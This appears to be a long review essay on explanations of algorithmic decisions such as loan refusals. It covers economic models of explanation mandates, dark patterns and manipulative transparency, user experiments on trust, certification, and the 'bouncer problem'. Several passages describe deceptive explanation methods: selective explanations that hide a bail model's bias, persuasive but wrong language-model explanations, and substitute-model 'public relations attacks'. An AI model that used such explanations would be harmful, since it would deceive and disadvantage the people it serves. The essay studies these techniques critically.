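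When customers choose mainly by explanation, the two firms settle on the same quality. Solving the model for this case gives each firm a price of t(1 − ξ) and a profit of

t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β).

The first term is the firm's revenue from half the market, and the second is its spending on quality. At full explanation, the revenue is zero but the spending remains, so both firms leave the market and the customers the law was meant to help have nobody to buy from.

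The harm begins only at very high levels of explanation, though. If t and β are both 1, each firm's profit falls from 0.49 with no explanation to 0.04 at a level of 90%, and reaches zero at about 98.6%. Below that level, customers gain from both better explanations and lower prices.

Mohammadi and colleagues also find that if both firms use the same explanation method and ξ exceeds 4/(9βt), the model has no equilibrium, meaning no combination of qualities and prices that both firms would stick to. This is weaker evidence of harm, because a model without an equilibrium doesn't predict what will happen to customers. If customers care little about explanations or quality is cheap, so that βt is below 4/9, the policy-maker can require full explanation without either problem.

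The result assumes that firms differ only in quality, price and explanations, whereas real banks also differ in their branches, brands and other products. It also assumes that explanations cost nothing to produce, that competitors don't copy models and customers don't game them, and that explaining a model more fully doesn't make it less accurate. Most importantly for Alice, it assumes that firms can explain too little but can't mislead, so the economic model leaves out the conflict over which facts an explanation contains.

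The model also predicts more openness than we see. Without regulation, two firms with different methods would choose an explanation level of 1 − 1/(36βt), which is 97% when t and β are 1. Real companies rarely explain decisions to consumers at all, so they must face costs or have motives that the model omits. Mohammadi and colleagues find that mandatory explanation generally raises total welfare, although in some markets a voluntary standard does as well. Their result is a reason not to require full detail, but hardly a reason to drop the requirement to explain.

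### Legitimate reasons to explain less

Providers do have good reasons to limit explanations, and some of these reasons protect users as well.

Trade secrets encourage companies to invest in better models. If a competitor could rebuild a bank's credit model from the explanations in its letters to applicants, the competitor would get for free what the bank had spent years paying to develop. Fewer banks would then improve their models, and applicants would face cruder decisions. But this benefit to users is indirect, and secrecy doesn't help an applicant find a mistake in her own case. As of 2022, Mohammadi and colleagues knew of no documented case in which explanations had led to copying.

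The risk of gaming is a stronger reason to keep algorithms opaque. According to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), most firms do so and cite the risk that users will game them. When users do, honest customers share the cost. If a lender has 1,000 honest borrowers and its explanations help 20 fraudsters take €10,000 each, it has to charge every honest borrower an extra €200 to recover the €200,000.

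The strength of this argument depends on the feature. An applicant can easily overstate her income on a form that nobody checks, and doing so makes her no more likely to repay. If she instead learns that missed payments count against her and starts paying on time, she becomes a better borrower and the bank gains too. A bank worried about gaming therefore has reason to hide the features people can fake, but much less reason to hide the rest.

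Greene and colleagues note that explanations sometimes let an attacker deduce sensitive information about the earlier customers whose records the builder used to train the model. For example, some counterfactual methods look for a real applicant who resembles Alice but got the loan, and the explanation may then reveal that person's details. The provider can reduce the risk by being vague, but a letter that tells Alice to "increase your income" is much less useful than one that gives her an amount. Alice's interest in a specific explanation therefore conflicts with earlier customers' interest in privacy, and a bank that gives her a vague one isn't simply protecting itself.

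Finally, there is little point in paying for information that nobody uses. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people rights to information about automated decisions, but Greene and colleagues report that few consumers know of these rights and even fewer exercise them. Explanation software may be free, but a bank also has to check the output and consider its legal risks, such as whether a counterfactual amounts to a promise of a loan. Customers may pay for this work. They also have to spend time reading the explanations, and Chromik and colleagues cite studies in which this effort could outweigh the benefit users saw.

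This is a good reason not to attach a long explanation to every film recommendation, but it does little to justify refusing one to Alice, who has asked. Demand may also be low because people don't know they can ask, or have learned to expect useless answers.

Most of these reasons concern what a provider tells the public. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) separates "audit transparency", which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and outcomes, from "operational transparency" for users and the people the system evaluates. A regulator bound to confidentiality won't sell the model to a competitor or use it to game a loan application. Concerns about trade secrets and gaming can therefore justify a short letter to Alice, but they give the bank little reason to withhold the same information from a regulator.

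### When an explanation becomes manipulation

A provider with no good reason to hide anything can still explain its system in a way that works against the user. Designers use the term "dark pattern" for an interface that someone has built to trick people into acting against their own interests. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, apply five known categories of dark pattern to explanations:

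- **Nagging** interrupts the user with something she didn't ask for. She clicks on "Why was this recommended to me?" and gets the explanation, but the advertiser's page opens as well.
- **Obstruction** makes the explanation hard to find or read. The provider buries it in the profile settings or fills it with pages of technical language.
- **Sneaking** gives the explanation a hidden purpose. A map application justifies a route by listing the shops along it.
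- **Interface interference** steers the user away from the explanation. When she opens it, a booking site starts a countdown on the price she was offered.
- **Forced action** makes the user do something first. An online shop explains its recommendation only after she has placed an order.

Chromik and colleagues devised these examples to provoke discussion and did not measure how common they are. They also point out that even when a designer is honest, a full list of inputs would look like obstruction and a short selection may distort the user's picture of the system. We therefore can't identify a dark pattern from the length of an explanation alone. They suggest testing explanations against a placebo, an explanation with no useful content, to see whether users learn anything from the real one.

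In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), the philosopher Hao Wang argues that disclosure can manipulate people even when it is accurate. His example is the FICO score, which more than 90% of American lenders use to judge borrowers. The public can find out what kinds of data go into it, including whether people pay their bills on time. Wang argues that people adjust their behaviour to the score and gradually come to see its standards as natural. They stop asking whether the system is arbitrary or unfair, while lenders profit from disciplined borrowers who pay interest and seldom default.

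Wang draws on a theory that manipulation exploits people's weaknesses to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, thinks this theory can't support Wang's conclusion. Following norms is an ordinary human trait, and it is odd to call it a weakness only when a lender benefits. Any unfairness in the scoring system existed before anyone disclosed how it works, and there is no evidence that people would resist the system more if it were secret. Exploiting a weakness also isn't always manipulation. A manager who openly threatens an employee's career exploits her vulnerability, but this is coercion rather than manipulation.

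Klenk nevertheless agrees that transparency can be manipulative, and offers a different test. On his "indifference view", an influence is manipulative if someone uses it to achieve an effect but did not choose it to reveal reasons to the other person. Suppose a company explains its algorithm in a video. This isn't manipulative if the company chose video because people learn well that way, but it is if the company chose video to win favour, even if viewers happen to learn something.

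This test fits the selection of explanations well. Alice's bank may send her a counterfactual that is true and useful, but if the bank chose it only to prevent a complaint, the bank has manipulated her. The test also covers providers who mean no harm, which may make it too broad. Klenk's examples of suspect motives include using a method merely because it comes with the developers' software. Many of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues surveyed choose methods out of habit, and it seems harsh to call that manipulation.

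Motives are also hard to establish, especially in a company where many people shape an explanation. Klenk suggests looking at which means of explaining were available and which the provider chose. To do this, an examiner would need to see the explanations the bank rejected.

Ulrik Franke pointed out that following the norms behind a credit score can be in people's own interest. Wang answered that society has a moral duty to care about manipulative transparency, whether or not individuals mind it. Franke later connected worries about such manipulation with "positive liberty", the ideal of living according to one's higher self, which governments can abuse by deciding for people what their higher selves want. Klenk (2024) replied in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* that the indifference view does not depend on this ideal. That seems right, since the view concerns only why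 the provider chose its explanation and leaves the user free to decide how to live.

In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations meant for recourse, such as counterfactuals, invite abuse, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. The title recalls "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until one gives a publishable result. Providers can likewise try one counterfactual after another until one suits their interests. And because the explanation gives Alice something to do, it turns her attention away from whether the bank's rule was fair.

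Many applicants would still rather get a loan than understand more deeply why they were refused, and a counterfactual helps them more directly. But the two aims can conflict. In the earlier loan example, the woman needed to know that her gender had counted against her in order to understand the refusal, and that fact was useless as advice on getting a loan.

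## Experiments on users: what explanations do to trust and judgement

A provider gains from a self-serving explanation only if people respond to it. Researchers have tested people's responses by giving them different explanations of an AI system's output and measuring what they then believe or do.

### Convincing people and informing them

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney, who worked on a system that recommended books, pointed out that an explanation can promote a book or help people judge whether they would like it. To tell these apart, they asked people to rate a book from the explanation alone and then again after reading about the book. If the first rating was higher, the explanation had oversold the book. Earlier research had found that a summary of how similar users had rated an item convinced people most easily, but Bilgic and Mooney found that such summaries made people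 overestimate the books. People judged more accurately when the explanation listed keywords from the book's description or their own past ratings that had led to the recommendation.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues adapted the photocopier experiment to a prototype that gave nutrition advice. Some participants got a real explanation, some got an explanation with no content and some got none. The empty explanation produced about as much trust as the real one. But only 30 people took part, about ten in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

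### A biased model that law students would deploy

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether the explanations they had built for their bail model could win over people who would reject the model itself. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew bail decisions in depth and the rest had some familiarity. Each student first marked which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should not. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

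The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted it to use. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw one of four displays, chosen at random. They answered yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
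|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 88% |

All three explanations gave the same output as the model in 97–99% of cases, and the instructions warned that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes. The students' written reasons confirmed that they had mainly looked for race and gender.

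Lakkaraju and Bastani conclude that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the third explanation as after seeing the model itself. That number is fragile because only about ten students saw each display. The 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing it directly was a single student, and one more "yes" in that group would have cut the factor to about 5. The broader contrast is much more reliable. Roughly two students in twenty accepted the model when the display included race and gender, compared with about fifteen in twenty when it didn't.

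The yes-or-no question is useful because its answers can be compared with what similar students decided when they saw the model itself. But it doesn't measure how confident a student was, or whether she would follow the model in a particular case. Students also faced no consequences for answering "yes" too readily. And because no group judged the model without an explanation, we can't tell how much the favourable explanations raised trust and how much the unfavourable one lowered it.

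The 10% figure matters as much as the 88%, because an explanation that included race and gender discouraged students from trusting the model almost exactly as well as the full model did. People judged the model by the features they saw, so a candid explanation is valuable, but it is dangerous to show them only selected features.

### Wrong answers with convincing reasons

Those students had to judge a whole model, but people more often have to decide whether to accept a single answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had a language model write explanations for multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from medicine to history. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with the AI's answer and an explanation. Ten of the 40 answers were right. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

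Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The first pair of numbers understates how well people noticed mistakes. Someone who spots a mistake will probably credit her own knowledge, so the cases in which people relied on the explanation are disproportionately ones where they noticed nothing wrong. Across all answers, right ones scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, which is still a small difference on a seven-point scale.

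Trust also depended on how well people could check the answer. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, while on hard questions people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. In biology and medicine, trust was 5.10 for wrong answers and 4.76 for right ones. In mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, it was 3.95 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones.

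Fan and colleagues also varied the style of the explanations. A neutral tone backed by citations or statistics generally did best, while flattery and sympathy did worse. This makes a misleading explanation hard to recognise by its style, because an honest expert would write the same way.

Participants never saw an answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of their trust came from the explanation rather than the answer itself. Valdemar Danry and colleagues compared answers with and without explanations in a study for the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They asked 589 people to judge news headlines with the help of an AI that labelled each one true or false. When the label was wrong, adding a deceptive explanation written by a language model misled people more than the label alone. People found deceptive explanations less credible when the logic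 was faulty, so they paid some attention to the argument.

An explanation can have this effect even when nobody designed it to deceive. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants after seeing each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also got explanations. The researchers expected these to help them notice the errors.

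The researchers measured how far people's ratings departed from the system's. People moved away from the wrong scores, but those who saw explanations moved less. When the scores were accurate, explanations made little difference. Applicants whom the system had underrated would therefore have been better off without the explanations.

Experience may not protect people from the harmful effects of AI explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which AI systems that explained their recommendations could lead to worse decisions than systems that gave recommendations alone.

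### More detail about a loan refusal

The FCA tested explanations on a task close to Alice's. It showed 8,860 British adults five fictional credit applications and asked them to accept or challenge each decision, paying them for every correct judgement. Two decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- In one, the algorithm used incorrect data. It counted a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have.
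- In another, it relied entirely on debt-collection accounts and ignored everything else, including an income of £180,000.
- In the last, it failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the features the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt. The third added the sources and averages, and the fourth also gave the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows rounded results.

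| | Data list | Features | Features and data | Features, data and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted the incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the neglect of relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging an error | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

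The more detailed explanations helped slightly with incorrect data but made people considerably worse at challenging a bad rule. All four groups judged the two correct decisions about equally well, so the explanations did not simply make people accept everything. The FCA's researchers suggest that people who saw how the algorithm worked checked whether it had followed its own logic rather than whether that logic was sensible. They offer this as a hypothesis, because the experiment did not test why people answered as they did.

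Some of these errors may not have been errors. The FCA counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' simplified predictions of who would miss a payment. A participant who accepted the refusal of someone earning £280,000 may have thought that debts matter more than income. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show whether explaining a decision is better or worse than not explaining it.

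The results show how a lender could go wrong by asking customers which letter they like. If it tested these four letters with a satisfaction survey, the version with the exact rule would score highest. That version was the worst at helping people challenge bad decisions, so the lender would also get fewer complaints and might sincerely believe it had chosen the clearest letter.

### Harm that nobody intended

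Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainability pitfalls*, call such effects pitfalls: unexpected harms from explanations when nobody means to manipulate the user. They distinguish these from dark patterns, which in their view include designs that put growth ahead of users' interests. The two can have the same effect on the user, and a designer who knows of a pitfall can exploit it. A company could also move from a pitfall to a dark pattern without anyone deciding to deceive users, if it tries many explanations and keeps whichever gets the most people to use its product.

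Their main example comes from an experiment by Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to fetch food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that took identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in plain English, one only announced its next move, and one displayed numbers without labels. Participants didn't know that these numbers were the values the robot's software assigned to each possible move.

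The participants were 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no AI background. Some people in both groups took the numbers as a sign of intelligence. One student wrote that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence", and several expected to be able to use the numbers later, though they couldn't make sense of them now. People without an AI background sometimes thought the robot was clever because they couldn't understand it.

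The rankings show a more limited effect than these comments suggest. The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. The other group showed no clear preference on intelligence, and had less confidence in the robot with numbers than in the other two. So the evidence for a general faith in numbers is weaker among ordinary users than among people who might later build AI systems.

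On all five measures, including confidence and intelligence, the students preferred the robot that gave reasons. But its software had learned to produce the kind of reasons a person might give for such a move, whereas the numbers determined what the robot did. The students therefore had most confidence in the explanation that was easiest to follow, although it was less faithful than the numbers, which they couldn't read.

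Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that make people stop and think, for example by having them consider what the system would have done in a slightly different situation. They also want designers to test explanations on different kinds of users, since nobody had predicted how people would respond to the numbers.

### When the provider wants compliance and the patient wants a cause

The goals of health apps that suggest what might be causing a person's symptoms can conflict with the patient's. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021) describes the app's goal as creating enough trust for patients to follow its instructions about where to seek care, which reduces the burden on the health system. The patient wants to know what is wrong with her. These goals are compatible if the app is right,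 since a patient with an ordinary headache is better off avoiding a day in a waiting room. If the app is wrong, an explanation that persuades her to comply could hurt her.

The researchers showed 750 healthy people in Britain a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine, which is common, or temporal arteritis, a rare disease that also causes head pain. The chatbot gave one of three explanations or none:

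- It named the symptoms that had led to the diagnosis.
- It told the user which disease it would have suggested if she had lacked a certain symptom.
- It said that 8,217 people with her symptoms had received the same diagnosis.

Participants then answered twelve questions about their trust in the explanation and their understanding of it. The type of explanation had no significant effect for either migraine (p = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (p = 0.09), though the result for temporal arteritis was closer to the usual threshold of 0.05. Woodcock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that different explanations produce significantly different levels of trust when people know little about a disease, which is more than these tests support.

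The result is evidence against the idea that a provider can raise trust at will by changing a sentence, but it is also a little worrying. The researchers used the figure of 8,217 for both diseases, although one is far rarer than the other. They chose a large number because, in interviews, smaller ones had made the AI seem less advanced. People who saw this figure did not trust the AI significantly less than people who learned which symptoms mattered. The researchers also surveyed ten commercial symptom checkers and found that they relied on just these two types of explanation.

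The participants watched a video about someone else's headache, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations would change what a sick person does.

### Decision-makers who would rather not know

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that the recipient wants to understand the system. Chan (2026) tested this assumption in *Preference for Explainable AI* with people acting as loan officers for a private American lender, deciding on real loans of $10,000. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that 2,512 people took part online. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, an AI rated one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation or override it and approve both loans. Some earned a bonus that depended on repayment.

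In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were especially likely to choose the scores and avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment.

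When Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, so people with a bonus weren't just saving time. They seem to have avoided learning that the AI was penalising women or people who weren't white, because they would then have had to choose between their bonus and doing what they thought was right.

Participants who saw such an explanation were more likely to override the AI. They were making a moral choice that the explanation had brought to their attention, not correcting a mistake about risk, since the AI's recommendation was the most profitable one.

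In this case, the loan officer did not want the explanation, although it was honest and available. Her bonus gave her the same interest as the lender, while the borrower bore the consequences of her ignorance. A bank could buy excellent explanation software and still pay its staff in a way that ensures few of them use it.

A second experiment found a more innocent reason for ignoring explanations, which is that people may not see how to use them. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether a two-year employment gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, they would know not to trust the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when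 Chan guided people through the logic. Low demand for explanations is therefore poor evidence that they would be useless.

### When explanations and evidence help

The strongest evidence that people can handle AI advice sensibly comes from a study of fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and stated its certainty as a percentage. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the AI's certainty, and the third group got neither. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

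Participants could either use the AI's verdict or call for more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to this. So, unlike in the job applicant experiment, explanations did not noticeably increase reliance on wrong verdicts.

Warren and colleagues credit the documents, which participants named as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else. Only three people never opened one. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked the links only 10–28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably explains much of the difference, although the researchers had also designed the task to leave participants little else to do. Since every group had the documents, we can't tell from the study how people would have done without them.

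Explanations partly replaced this checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those with one. The reduced checking did no measurable harm, because the explanations drew on the same documents and a suspicious reader could compare the two. One participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation. If a provider offered the explanation without the documents, users would have the same convenience but lose their means of checking.

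Having something to compare with also helped in the other experiments. In the FCA's study, 92–95% of people caught the incorrect data, because they could see that the applicant's details did not match the algorithm's. Fan and colleagues found that people resisted wrong answers best when they knew the subject. They also cite research in which people caught a model's errors by following a debate between two language models, even on topics beyond their expertise.

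In a small test within the bail study, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six students ask their own questions about the biased model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, using software that could answer them. Only one student said they would trust the model. Six people are too few to give a reliable percentage, but the result makes sense, since a student who can ask about race no longer depends on the provider to mention it.

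People also need a reason to read an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Each participant made a first guess, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. To check whether people were reading the explanations, the researchers hid an instruction in one of them, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it.

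The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI's answer matched everyone's first guess, so participants had no reason to read on. The result therefore does not prove that explanations are useless to most people. Across all the tasks, participants took almost twice as long to make their final choice when the AI's answer differed from theirs. It seems reasonable to read an explanation mainly when it might change one's mind, but people who do this can miss a mistake that they and the AI both make.

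Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% for first guesses to 72.3% for final choices. These figures include people who never saw an explanation, so the rise does not show that explanations helped. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so participants may have improved simply by following its suggestions.

### What a laboratory leaves out

In all of these experiments, researchers with nothing to sell decided what people would see. The results show how a misleading explanation can affect people who receive it, but not how often companies give one.

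A company might be more persuasive than the researchers were. Fan and colleagues compared a fixed set of styles, whereas a company with millions of users can test new wordings every week and keep the ones that work. Fan and colleagues also found that participants aged 18 to 24 barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, while older participants did so more clearly. A company knows a good deal about its users, so it could reserve its most doubtful explanations for those least likely to question them.

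On the other hand, people with something at stake may be harder to mislead. Someone who has been refused a mortgage can ask a friend or a lawyer, and has more reason to do so than a study participant paid a few pounds an hour. Chan's participants decided about real loans, but they were recruited online and had neither a loan officer's training nor a supervisor who might ask why they had ignored a warning.

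Most of the experiments were also too short to show whether people learn, which they must do for repeated dealings to keep a provider honest. Fan and colleagues followed trust over a session of 40 questions, three quarters of which had wrong answers. Trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5. After participants had distrusted ten answers in a row, their average trust in the next one was close to 2. But these participants may have been sceptical from the start, so this doesn't show that bad experiences lowered their trust.

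Participants usually knew nothing about the organisation behind the AI either, so these studies do not show how its reputation or an outsider's opinion would affect their trust. Experiments of this kind also could not show whether Alice's bank had tried several versions of its letter and kept the one that brought the fewest complaints.

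## Internal and external explainers: whom users trust and what an outsider can verify

Alice knows that the bank wrote her letter. Miller points out in his survey of the social sciences that people interpret an explanation in light of what they think the explainer is trying to do, so she may wonder what the bank gains by naming her income. If an ombudsman told her the same thing, she might simply believe it, but she would be right to do so only if the ombudsman had found out something she couldn't.

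### Trust in the letter, the model and the bank

Alice can believe that the letter gives the real reason for the refusal, that the model is good at predicting who repays, and that the bank means to treat her fairly. She can hold one of these beliefs without the others. She might accept the letter as accurate but think the model is a poor one because it counts a single missed payment against her, or she might trust the model's predictions but doubt that the letter gives the real reason.

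In Fan and colleagues' study, the participants who judged exam answers based their trust mostly on the explanation itself. People may therefore judge an explanation without thinking much about its source, at least when nobody draws attention to the source.

A good explanation can also raise users' trust in a system without improving their opinion of its developers. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to adjust a virtual machine to produce a soft-boiled egg. Software recommended slightly wrong settings, and participants had five attempts to correct them. For the first three eggs, they saw only the recommended settings. For the next three, they also got an explanation of which settings to change and by roughly how much.

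The explanations seem to have helped. Participants cooked 54% of the eggs perfectly with an explanation and 29% without one, and their total score on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2 out of 95. But their rating of the developers' intentions stayed at 3.4 out of 5. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so practice may account for some of both improvements. Participants also had little reason to suspect the developers of an egg machine, so the study can't show how an explanation affects someone who already distrusts a system's developers.

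People care who is behind a system when the decision is about them. Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, interviewed seven AI practitioners and seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly about jobs. Both groups linked their trust in a system to their trust in the people who build and use it. One practitioner thought it important that the system's owner did not recommend things "in the company's interest".

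The two groups disagreed about what would help. Several practitioners thought it important to tell clients how their team works, for example how it prepares its data, but none of the decision subjects mentioned this. Some decision subjects found explanations of individual recommendations too complex, and one pointed out that anyone with time to study them could have made the decision without help. There were only 14 interviewees, some of them recruited through the researchers' friends and colleagues, so we can't tell how common these views are.

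### Does an outsider's approval raise trust?

If people distrust the company, it could ask someone else to vouch for its system. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, tested a version of this with 181 people, who rated three fictional job applicants before and after seeing a recommendation. They measured the "weight of advice", the fraction of the gap between the first rating and the recommendation that a participant closed. Someone who first rates an applicant at 60, sees a recommendation of 80 and settles on 65 has moved 5 points out of 20, a weight of 0.25.

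| Where the recommendation came from | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The AI system alone | 0.06 |
| The AI system, after participants had set its priorities | 0.30 |
| A colleague who had used the AI system | 0.25 |
| The AI system, after an experienced colleague had verified its recommendations | 0.33 |

Only the group with verified recommendations differed significantly from the first group (p = 0.011, against a threshold of 0.0125 corrected for multiple comparisons). The group that set the priorities did almost as well and narrowly missed the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that verification works better than giving participants control.

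The "third party" in this study was a fictional colleague, who in our terms is an internal explainer or close to one. The researchers had scripted every recommendation, and a single sentence about the colleague's check was enough to make people rely on the recommendations more. A provider could easily add such a sentence, and the study gives no reason to think that users would notice if the check had been careless.

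Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, in *Social Explainability of AI*, studied approval from a real outside body. They start from the observation that most of us board planes without understanding how they fly, because we trust the institutions that regulate them. They showed 350 people in Britain online advertisements with different explanations of why the advertisement had appeared:

- A technical explanation listed percentages for factors such as search history and time of day.
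- A certification told the user that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, had certified the system.
- A statement of values promised that the company respected the user's privacy and would not pass on her data.
- A disclosure named an earlier search that had led to the advertisement and promised to delete the data after 24 hours.

Participants then rated their trust from 0 to 5. Those who described their digital skills as excellent trusted the system most when they got the technical explanation. Those with the weakest skills trusted it least with that explanation and more with the other three, which the researchers call "social" explanations. This pattern holds for the social explanations as a group, so it doesn't show how certification alone affects trust among people with weak skills.

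Users' trust did not differ significantly between a regulator's certification, a statement of the company's values and a disclosure. This is surprising, because anyone can promise to respect privacy. People may pay little attention to who is reassuring them about an advertisement, where little is at stake. Adding a short fact about the user's own searches raised trust in both the certification and the company's promise. The average trust score was only 2.32, so none of the explanations made people very trusting.

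The researchers recognise that explanations can lead people to trust a system they would not trust if they understood it. That risk seems greatest for users with weak digital skills, who benefit most from a reassurance they can understand but are least able to check whether it is justified.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that trust seals for AI systems generally had no effect on trust, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. This could partly reflect personality, since people who trust institutions may also trust AI systems more readily. Participants most wanted seals that verify the system, although they understood these the least. Several of Vereschak and colleagues' interviewees said that a certificate matters only if one can trust the organisation behind it.

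The effect of a label may also depend on how trustworthy the system already seems. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes earlier research on a "trust tipping point", in which labels raised trust in systems that seemed less trustworthy but made no difference once a system seemed trustworthy enough. If this holds generally, labels raise trust most in the systems that most need scrutiny, which is good if the labels are hard to get and bad otherwise.

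*A consumer perspective of AI certification*, by Blösser and Weihrauch, reports an online experiment covering four kinds of AI decision. Consumers approved of non-profit certifiers more than for-profit ones, and of the government most of all. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many people liked the idea of a central body producing labels, though one thought that users should certify AI themselves, "quite democratically". People may not act on these opinions when they meet an actual label.

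None of these experiments gave people the same explanation and varied only whether it came from the company or an independent body. Such comparisons are scarce, so we don't know how much more Alice would believe the ombudsman than the bank. A useful experiment would include both accurate and misleading explanations. If people believed the ombudsman more in both cases, attributing an explanation to an independent body would increase trust without making that trust more appropriate.

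### The bouncer problem

An outsider's opinion is worth more than the bank's only if the outsider can check the bank's explanation. Alice is in the weakest position to do so because she can see only her details, the decision and one letter. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a company that makes decisions over the internet to a bouncer at a club. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will hide this by inventing a reason they might accept, such as their white shoes. Someone he rejects can confirm that they are wearing white shoes and were turned away, but not that everyone in white shoes is turned away.

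Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation can never expose such a lie. They assume that Alice can check whether the explanation fits her details and whether it fits the decision. The bank can satisfy both conditions in three steps:

1. It makes its decision with the real model, which uses a forbidden feature such as age.
2. It finds another model that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision for this applicant.
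3. It explains the second model instead of the first.

Suitable substitutes are easy to find. Exactly half of all possible rules that use only permitted features would refuse any given applicant, so a rule chosen at random works half the time. Le Merrer and Trédan call this substitution a public relations attack. It is much easier than fairwashing a whole model, because the substitute has to match the real model for only one person.

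They also show how to automate the attack on a decision tree, a model that reaches its decision through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who are over 60 and earn less than €3,000 a month. When a man of 62 who earns €2,800 applies, the bank's software copies the tree, deletes the question about age and keeps the branch he followed, so the new tree uses only income. The bank can then explain his refusal by telling him that it refuses everyone who earns less than €3,000.

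If a woman of 49 with the same income and otherwise identical permitted features gets the loan, the rule in the man's letter is false. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair, and prove that one always exists if the model's decisions depend on a forbidden feature. An examiner who tested every possible applicant would find one, but no one can do that for a model with dozens of inputs.

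One experiment used 30 neural networks trained on the German Credit data to see how many tests are needed in practice. It treated employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features, and replaced these features for 50 clients with those of other clients. Replacing all four changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%.

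If each test has a chance *p* of revealing an incoherent pair, and an examiner will accept a chance α of missing the problem, she needs

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

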